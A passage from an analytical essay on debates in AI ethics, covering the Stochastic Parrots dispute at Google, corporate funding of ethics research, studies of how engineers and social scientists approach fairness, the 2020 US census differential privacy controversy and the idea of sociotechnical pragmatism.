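A critical paper doesn't have to survey the field, but it should include any finding that would change its conclusion. Research on reducing bias would meet that standard if the methods worked well, but Goldberg's earlier results suggest that some of them didn't. The team revised the paper before publication, so nobody can properly check Dean's complaint against the published version. Goldberg, who had read an earlier draft, thought the final version was much better.

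Part of this exchange was people talking past each other. Goldberg had read the section on harms as instructions for how models should behave. Others read it as a list of risks for users to weigh, and he agreed that on their reading most of his disagreement disappeared. Another reader thought he was treating the web as a fair picture of the world. He answered that he meant only that a model trained on Reddit reflects how people write on Reddit. The remaining disagreement was about whether to deal with prejudice in the training data or in the products people build on the model.

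Goldberg also thought size was the wrong target, since a small model can be just as biased or wasteful. Patterson and colleagues' figures support him on energy. GShard, a Google translation model with 619 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), took 24 megawatt-hours to train, because only a small part of the model runs at a time. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took 1,287 megawatt-hours. Another commenter pointed out that smaller datasets can leave out minorities. A widely used German credit dataset has 1,000 entries and might not include any of the country's 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority.

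### Which claims have held up

By late 2026 the warnings in "Stochastic Parrots" about trust and training data had held up better than its account of what language models could do. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Companies still disclose little about the text they train their leading models on, so outsiders can't check what is in it.

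"Stochastic Parrots" was partly right in its prediction about bias. Models do pick up prejudices, but the hiring audits described earlier found that some models favoured women and, in one study, Black applicants. An account based on who writes most of the web doesn't predict that, though later stages of training may explain it.

The paper's doubts about what language models can do are now out of date. Bender and colleagues thought it "far from clear" that work on large models was bringing researchers closer to machines that understand language. Models now write and test working software and prove theorems that nobody had proved before, which they could not do by exploiting cues in a test or repeating familiar text. The paper also defined language models as systems that learn to predict strings of text, but developers now train them further on people's ratings of their answers and on tasks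 where a program checks the result. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could retrain models often enough to keep up with changes in language. Companies now release new models every few months.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the phrase "stochastic parrot" bundles together several claims, so refuting one of them doesn't stop people from using it. This seems right. One claim is that models can only recombine what they have seen, which is false of current systems. Another is that a model's text expresses no intention to communicate, which test scores alone can't settle. Two people arguing about whether a model "understands" may be thinking of different claims.

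Some people sympathetic to the paper now use the phrase "stochastic parrots" more narrowly. The newsletter Cybernetic Forests no longer uses it for systems of cooperating agents, and Mitchell doesn't apply it to whole AI systems. Bender remains sceptical of the wider field and denies, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies (Bender, 2026).

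### Company money in AI ethics

Google's influence on this research went well beyond its own staff. Simonite reports that Google and Microsoft were the only corporate sponsors of an early workshop on fairness in machine learning in 2016. By 2019 DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter had joined them in sponsoring a conference that grew partly out of the workshop. That conference later accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper. After Gebru's departure the organisers dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company.

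In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four prominent universities had received money from large technology companies. They argued that such money can improve a company's image, influence which questions academics ask and help the company find sympathetic experts. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) raised similar concerns about the fairness conference.

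The usual reply is that company funding doesn't show a result to be false. The carbon correction is a good example. Most of its authors worked for Google, which had an interest in a lower number, but the lower number was right, and only Google had the records to show this. Google also paid Gebru and Mitchell, whose team helped persuade the company to limit its face recognition service.

But funding can mislead readers even if every published result is true. Suppose a company's researchers complete 20 sound studies of its products, and 10 of them find harm. If the company's lawyers block 5 of those 10, outsiders will see 15 studies, and only a third of them will find harm, instead of half. Checking the 15 published studies would not reveal the problem. In April 2021 some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal asked industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work, which would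 at least warn readers that something might be missing.

### What the case shows about motive

Different ideas of evidence explain little of what happened at Google. Dean and Gebru were both engineers, and both accepted that a paper should take account of relevant research. Complaints about citations normally end in a revision, which Gebru had offered to discuss. The conference's reviewers also accepted the paper. Missing citations are therefore unlikely to have been the whole reason for what Google did.

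Commercial interest is a plausible reason for Google's objections to the paper. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders were among those who objected. A Google employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew as it came closer "to search and ads". After Gebru left, another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained that company lawyers had toned down a different paper on language models and removed references to Google's technology.

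Google may have acted for reasons that involved power but not the profits from language models. The paper contained no new findings and discussed OpenAI's model as well as Google's, and Dean had encouraged Gebru to think about the technology's drawbacks. Gebru had also spent years criticising managers over their treatment of women and Black employees, and some people thought her team had intruded on the work of other responsible AI staff at Google. Google said that managers had been guarded about their objections because they feared she would spread them around the company.

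More than 200 Google employees soon signed a letter asking who had decided that the paper should be withdrawn, according to VentureBeat, and nearly 800 had signed within days. Six months later, Simonite still couldn't establish who had made the decision or why. NDTV reported that Dean eventually apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit.

Proof of a commercial motive would not make Google's objections wrong, and the error in the carbon figure doesn't show that Google acted out of concern for accuracy. Google's records of other reviews would be better evidence. If papers favorable to its products passed with similar gaps in their citations, while critical papers with such gaps did not, the case for company interest as the motive would be much stronger.

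Google's later rules are easier to assess than anyone's motive in 2020. In 2021 the company told researchers to expect firmer guidance on its goals, and a source there said that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. That gives people who sell language models a say in research about the models' risks.

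## Studies of the researchers and attempts to bring them together

Dean and Gebru were both engineers, so their quarrel at Google is poor evidence about how machine-learning researchers and social scientists differ. A few people have studied these differences directly by comparing what the two groups publish, mapping who works with whom, and persuading members of both to work together for a while.

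### What each group writes about fairness

Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 texts from sociology, law, communication and other human sciences. They recorded how each text defined fairness and what it recommended.

All 45 engineering reviews described fairness as the absence of discrimination in a system's results. Nineteen also treated it as a property that engineers can state mathematically and test, and 39 recommended changing the model or algorithm. In the human sciences, 23 of the 25 texts described fairness as shaped by history and power. Sixteen recommended bringing more perspectives into design, 11 recommended involving the people affected, and 7 defended refusing to build some systems, which none of the engineering reviews recommended.

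One would expect this contrast if the two groups had different frameworks, but the way Valença and de Souza Santos chose the texts could also have produced part of it. For engineering, they searched six databases for reviews published since 2017. A review usually lists every definition in use, so it will include the mathematical ones even if its authors don't favour them. For the human sciences, they used only Google Scholar, set no date limit, and searched for words such as "injustice" and "algorithmic harm". One of their two criteria for including a text was that it criticised engineers' approaches to fairness, so most of the texts were likely to criticise engineers. 20 of the 25 said AI practitioners fail to grasp the complexity of social life.

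The human-science fields they name in their criteria are communication, sociology, anthropology and law. A sample with few economists or criminologists can't show whether the divide is between disciplines or within social science, as the distinction between atomists and holists implies.

Each group also varies more than the contrast suggests. The most common complaint in the engineering reviews was that nobody can define fairness without knowing the context, and several said that technical methods don't reach the root causes of discrimination. Many of the engineers had evidently heard their critics' main point and agreed with it. Thirteen of these reviews recommended keeping people involved in the system's development, and five recommended legal regulation. Ten of the human-science texts also recommended legal frameworks.

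Valença and de Souza Santos illustrate what engineers miss with a case from Rio de Janeiro, where gunmen killed several Uber drivers after navigation software sent them into militia-controlled areas. No fairness metric would have detected this danger. But an engineer could agree that the software should have avoided those streets and call the deaths a safety failure. That part of the disagreement is about how to classify the problem, which matters mainly if a company has a fairness team but nobody responsible for considering dangers such as militias.

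Published texts are also indirect evidence of what people think, since authors write to suit their journals. A survey that put the same cases to both groups, including economists, would be much better evidence. Valença and de Souza Santos plan to collect the experiences of software practitioners next, which would at least show whether working engineers think as their literature suggests.

### Who works with whom

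Co-authorship can be measured without first defining fairness. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. The groups were AI safety, which is largely about keeping advanced systems under control, and AI ethics, which is largely about present harms, so the figure doesn't show how often social scientists and machine-learning researchers work together. A computer scientist who invents a fairness metric and a sociologist who thinks metrics miss the point would both count as ethics researchers, and a paper they wrote together would count towards the 83.1 per cent.

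The figure is also an imperfect measure of the split between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller labelled papers by counting keywords, and labelled authors by their papers. Co-authors share at least one paper, so the method itself makes them more likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject, but by their own count, 51 per cent of the authors with two or more papers had used both kinds of keyword.

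They also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups, and concluded that a few people hold the field together. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the effect comes from some people having many co-authors, whatever the subject.

In *Making problems*, Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at disciplines. Their team included sociologists, an anthropologist, a philosopher and specialists in the statistics of science. They collected 5,455 papers on AI and ethics, and Nees Jan van Eck mapped the 1,000 most relevant by linking papers that cited each other or had citations in common. On the map, the papers grouped fairly clearly by discipline. People in the field told the team that this matched their experience, and that discussions often stayed within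 disciplines even in joint projects.

David Moats had already tried to map the same collection and found hardly any separate clusters. One of his maps linked papers to the keywords in their abstracts. One would expect this pattern if researchers used the same words but read different authors, and it is probably the most direct evidence for the diagnosis in any of these studies. It is only suggestive, because the two men also used different software and settings, and the team was unsure which picture was more accurate.

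### Asking data scientists to study their critics

Moats had earlier tried to bring the two groups together. *You Social Scientists Love Mind Games* (2019), which he wrote with Nick Seaver, describes an experiment in which they asked practising data scientists to analyse a collection of critical social science about data science. The data scientists were to use their own tools, such as topic modelling, which sorts texts into themes by finding words that tend to occur together. Moats and Seaver hoped this would start a discussion about both the criticisms and the limits of the tools. They made two attempts and met resistance.

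A reading group of data scientists, physicists and social scientists discussed *You Social Scientists Love Mind Games* in 2022. In a summary with the same title, Day reports that some members thought the participants had no way to succeed, because data scientists use quantitative methods to answer specific questions and the exercise didn't give them one. The group suggested that it might have worked better to ask the participants to read the papers and discuss them. Others thought that the purpose was the conversation and that it didn't matter whether the analysis produced anything.

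The complaint seems fair, because counting the words in an essay is a poor way to judge whether it is right. A data scientist who refused for that reason would be making a point the critics often make, so resistance to this exercise is weak evidence that data scientists resist the ideas.

### Eight months on a misinformation detector

*‘We have opened a can of worms’* (2024) describes a longer collaboration at a British research centre. Social scientists joined two data scientists who were building a tool to help moderators find misinformation on social media. For about eight months they met regularly, drew diagrams of each step in building the model, and wrote a paper together. They called their method collaborative ethnography because the data scientists helped observe and interpret their own work instead of leaving that to an outside observer.

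The model learned from claims that fact-checking organisations had already judged. When the social scientists asked how reliable those judgements were, the data scientists said that fact-checkers sometimes disagree about the same claim, which makes the labels uncertain. The data scientists also called their own field a "wild west" because it had no agreed way to measure progress, so researchers might compare a detector of medical misinformation with a detector of false election news.

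The data scientists recognised the ethical problems, such as the risk that a false alarm would censor a truthful post, but considered them outside the scope of their project. One of them asked, "We have opened a can of worms, what do we do about this?" The data scientists expected larger and better balanced data to overcome some of the tool's limits, but the social scientists thought that more data wouldn't be enough.

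The team took modest steps. Its data scientists published the code that had built their dataset, so that others could check their choices. The team recommended that anyone who publishes such a model include a report on its assumptions and limits, including the researchers' own values and political views. But the first technical papers came out on the original schedule and contained none of the joint findings.

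The social scientists drew three lessons. They thought critics should examine their own assumptions as well as their colleagues', and take some responsibility for the solution. They found it useful to begin with a shared concern and leave the methods vague until the team knew more. They also recommended writing together. As lead authors, they worried that they might misrepresent the data scientists' views, so they left time for everyone to object to each draft.

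The main obstacle in this account is the schedule of the data scientists' funded project. They understood the criticism well enough to help write it up, but they had their own deadlines and were not required to wait. Similarly, the developers in Amsterdam understood the welfare recipients' objections and carried on building. A research funder could address this directly by making the joint findings part of the technical project from the start. The team did not test whether their discussions had changed the detector's performance, so it is unknown whether this would improve it.

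### Whether friction is useful

People who organise such projects often want to clear up differences in vocabulary before the work begins. The fairness analytic that Mulligan and colleagues proposed after the COMPAS dispute is one tool for this. Moats and colleagues think that clearing up these differences first can be a mistake. They draw on the philosopher Patrice Maniglier, who argues that researchers find new ways of posing a problem when two ways of thinking about it fail to match.

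During his team's attempt to map AI ethics, Moats told a meeting that he couldn't make a map that worked, and Ludo Waltman, a specialist in the statistics of science, asked what he meant by "works". They discovered that Moats wanted to see opposing camps, because he had learned to make maps by studying quarrels on social media, while Waltman was looking for general patterns. As a result, the team stopped hoping that a map would reveal the true shape of the field and decided to use maps to start discussions among researchers.

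In one of those discussions, a participant described asking colleagues to define some overloaded terms. A social scientist had replied that they should leave the terms open so everybody could connect with them, and the participant had concluded that there was nothing more to discuss. This annoyed another participant, also a social scientist, who said that finding out where a term is unclear is part of the work.

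Chalmers's test favours whichever of these two people prefers definitions, because it bans the ambiguous word. Leaving a word open may well help a research group think, but it is much less useful to a hospital that has to choose patients for a programme. If the staff don't decide what "need" means, they will end up using the definition implied by the software's label, as happened when the label was cost.

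The evidence that friction helps is thin. At the end of their project, Moats and colleagues wrote down from memory when its direction had changed, and they themselves judged that the changes were good. Most of them worked part-time and without deadlines, and they already trusted one another when they had their best arguments. They acknowledge that a team needs common ground, which in their case included a commitment to evidence and some skill with data. Jalal and colleagues provide a stronger example because they responded to a social critique by proving a theorem about racial categories, and anyone can check the proof.

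Moats and colleagues also report that their disagreements did not follow the obvious divisions between technical and humanistic or quantitative and qualitative researchers. People with similar training sometimes disagreed, and some felt torn between two approaches. This is evidence against the view that there are two groups, each with its own framework, at least among people who volunteer for this kind of work.

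### The fight over census privacy

A dispute over the 2020 US census tested the diagnosis directly, because the people it described wrote a reply. US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person. In 2003 computer scientists proved that someone with enough statistics about a database can reconstruct the records in it. In 2018 the Bureau said it would protect the next census with differential privacy.

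Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any published result. An agency keeps within the limit by adding random noise to its figures before publishing them. A number called epsilon sets the limit. If epsilon is 0.1, one record can change a probability by at most about a tenth. A larger epsilon means weaker protection.

Many people who relied on census data were outraged that the Bureau would alter it on purpose. The Bureau's scientists were baffled, because they had been doing so since 1990. Their main method had been swapping, which exchanges an unusual household's records with those of a household nearby. To let outsiders judge the new system, the Bureau ran the 2010 census through it and published the results. But because the unaltered file was confidential, outsiders could compare these results only with the published 2010 figures, which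 swapping had altered.

boyd and Sarathy (2026), in *Differential Perspectives*, an essay that first appeared in 2022, argued that the root of the controversy was "epistemic". danah boyd, who also helped to describe the five traps, had spent four years doing fieldwork among people involved with the census, including 47 interviews on this subject. In the essay, she and Jayshree Sarathy say that census users suffered from two "statistical illusions". They took the published figures for "ground truth", and they thought the format of the data was a neutral choice.

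The format caused trouble because noise can turn a block of 2 people into a block of minus 3, and lawyers and judges would not have known what to do with negative counts. But if the Bureau raises every negative count to zero, it adds people to small places, and it must then take them from larger ones to keep the state's total right. Early versions of the system inflated small places in this way. Experts on differential privacy wanted to see the noisy figures before this correction so they could evaluate the system. They couldn't get them in time, so they never fully endorsed it.

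boyd and Sarathy criticised a 2021 study by a group of political scientists and statisticians, mostly at Harvard. The study had used simulated voting districts to estimate how the new system would affect the drawing of real ones. It found that errors in population counts were larger in racially mixed areas, and that districts could miss the required equality of population by five times the intended margin or more. According to boyd and Sarathy, the group published these results despite warnings about ground truth and ignored the biases in the 2010 figures.

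The group replied in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to know what would change if the Bureau replaced one system with another, and they didn't need to know the true population to find out. Similarly, a city can work out who will wait longer under a new bus timetable without knowing the perfect timetable. Courts and map-drawers treat census figures as exact, even though they know the figures aren't. Kenny and colleagues knew of no redistricting case after the 2020 census in which anyone had adjusted for the noise.

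They also pointed out that swapping could not have distorted their main results. Suppose an Asian couple with one child are the only Asian residents of their block, and the Bureau swaps their record with that of a white couple with one child in the next block. The published figures for the first block then show no Asian residents but still the right number of adults and children. Swapping worked this way throughout the census, so the 2010 population counts for each block matched the confidential file. The Bureau's own statisticians had used the published counts for a similar comparison.

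This is a good answer for results that depend on the number of people, as most of the group's main results did, but a weaker one for results that depend on race. In the example, a new system that put the Asian family back in the right block would bring the figures closer to the truth, but it would look like a change from the published 2010 data. So boyd and Sarathy's warning applies to some comparisons of this kind.

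### Two meanings of privacy

Kenny and colleagues also argued that the new system did little to protect each person's race, the information the Bureau most wanted to protect. When they guessed the race of North Carolina voters from surnames alone, they were wrong 40.9 per cent of the time. Adding the noisy census figures for each voter's neighbourhood cut the error rate to 15.5 per cent. They noted that the Bureau had set epsilon at 19.61, which in theory would allow one record to change a probability by a factor of more than 328 million.

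A group of experts on differential privacy had objected to an earlier version of this argument, arguing that a correct guess is not a breach of privacy. If the census shows that nearly everybody on a street is Black, a stranger can guess the race of a resident who never filled in the form, so the information can't have come from her record. boyd and Sarathy described this exchange as another argument about ground truth, and Kenny and colleagues replied that it was not.

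They seem to be right about that, and the exchange is a good case for banning the word "privacy". Kenny and colleagues agree that their guesses don't violate differential privacy, and nobody has to deny the error rates. The remaining question is whether the Bureau should try to prevent such guesses. It would have to publish less data on the racial make-up of neighbourhoods, which people use to check whether voting districts are fair to minorities.

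### When a diagnosis replaces an answer

The diagnosis fits many of the people boyd and Sarathy interviewed. Users were shocked to learn that the Bureau had been altering the data for decades, and the Bureau was surprised that they hadn't known. boyd and Sarathy showed drafts to 54 people involved in the dispute and took account of their comments, which is a good reason to trust the description. But many users became angrier when the Bureau tried to explain, which counts against the hope that people will stop quarrelling once they notice a misunderstanding.

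The diagnosis fits Kenny and colleagues badly. None of them was among the people interviewed. They cite the Bureau's own estimates that the 2020 census undercounted Black people by 3.3 per cent and Hispanic people by 5 per cent, so they can hardly have thought census figures were exact. boyd and Sarathy write that those who reject the new approach "prefer statistical illusions". Their description does not allow for someone who accepts that the data are uncertain but still thinks a particular change will do harm.

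A diagnosis can explain why someone holds a view, but it can't show that the view is false. It starts to replace an answer when nobody checks a claim that could be checked. Here the claim was that swapping had spoiled the comparison, and the Bureau's published documentation was enough to show that, for population counts, it hadn't. Another warning sign is that every reply seems to confirm the diagnosis, for instance because any objection looks like further attachment to the illusion.

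The method can also be used against anyone. The Bureau gave boyd access for her fieldwork and partly funded Sarathy, as they disclose in their essay, so a critic could attribute their conclusions to sympathy for the Bureau. That wouldn't help anyone find out what swapping does to a block's population.

Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, attribute the same anger to users' loss of accurate figures and influence. The Bureau had kept the population of every block exact under the old system but did not do so under the new one. Choosing epsilon also meant deciding how much accuracy to give up for confidentiality. The Bureau presented these value choices as technical matters, and its efforts to involve the public gave people little say over them. Authority over the data moved from statisticians to computer scientists, whose methods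 many long-standing users could not assess. On this account, users had reason to object even if they understood the system perfectly.

Both explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different advice. If users were under an illusion, the Bureau should change how people think about census data. If the Bureau left users out of decisions about values, it should let them help choose epsilon next time.

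### Sociotechnical pragmatism

Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, describe two narratives and propose a position between them that they hope both sides could accept. Sociotechnical dogmatism is the belief that technology drives progress and that slowing it down is misguided. Their example is the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that more technology can solve any material problem. Sociotechnical scepticism stresses the unacceptable risks of AI systems.

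Watson and colleagues think both narratives are partly right. Machine learning helped speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines, and the hospital risk score was biased against Black patients. But dogmatists overlook the unjust means behind some progress. Sceptics blame algorithms for faults found in most large organisations, and they leave themselves no way to compare imperfect options.

They break the dogmatic view into four premises: people can gather the relevant facts, there are values by which to judge them, the judgement will be favourable on balance, and technology is crucial to making it so. This helps show how deep a disagreement goes. A critic who thinks that one welfare model did more harm than good may reject only the third premise, and a successful pilot could change her mind. The pilot would not convince a critic who thinks nobody can collect the relevant facts without prejudice,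 because she would not trust it.

Their own position, sociotechnical pragmatism, is to judge each system in its context. They want the people concerned to decide how much error to tolerate and which goals to put first. They also want governments to try institutional reforms as well as technical ones, combine statistics with qualitative research, and give people a way to get mistakes corrected. The redesign of the Medicaid frailty algorithms would fit this position, since it changed an institutional rule as well as the data.

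One objection is that a position between two extremes doesn't rule out much when hardly anyone holds the extremes. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that few people accept strong versions of either narrative. In Amsterdam, the officials who built Smart Check and the welfare recipients who opposed it could both have called themselves pragmatists. Telling them that the people involved should decide how much error to tolerate wouldn't have helped, because both groups were involved and wanted different things.

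Experimenting isn't neutral in such a dispute either, since a pilot with real applicants already does what the opponents object to. A pragmatist can reply that judging a system in context may lead to a refusal to build it, which answers the charge that pragmatists always end up building something. But this won't satisfy someone who thinks a government has no right to score its citizens as suspects, because a pragmatist who weighs that objection against the benefits has already rejected her view.
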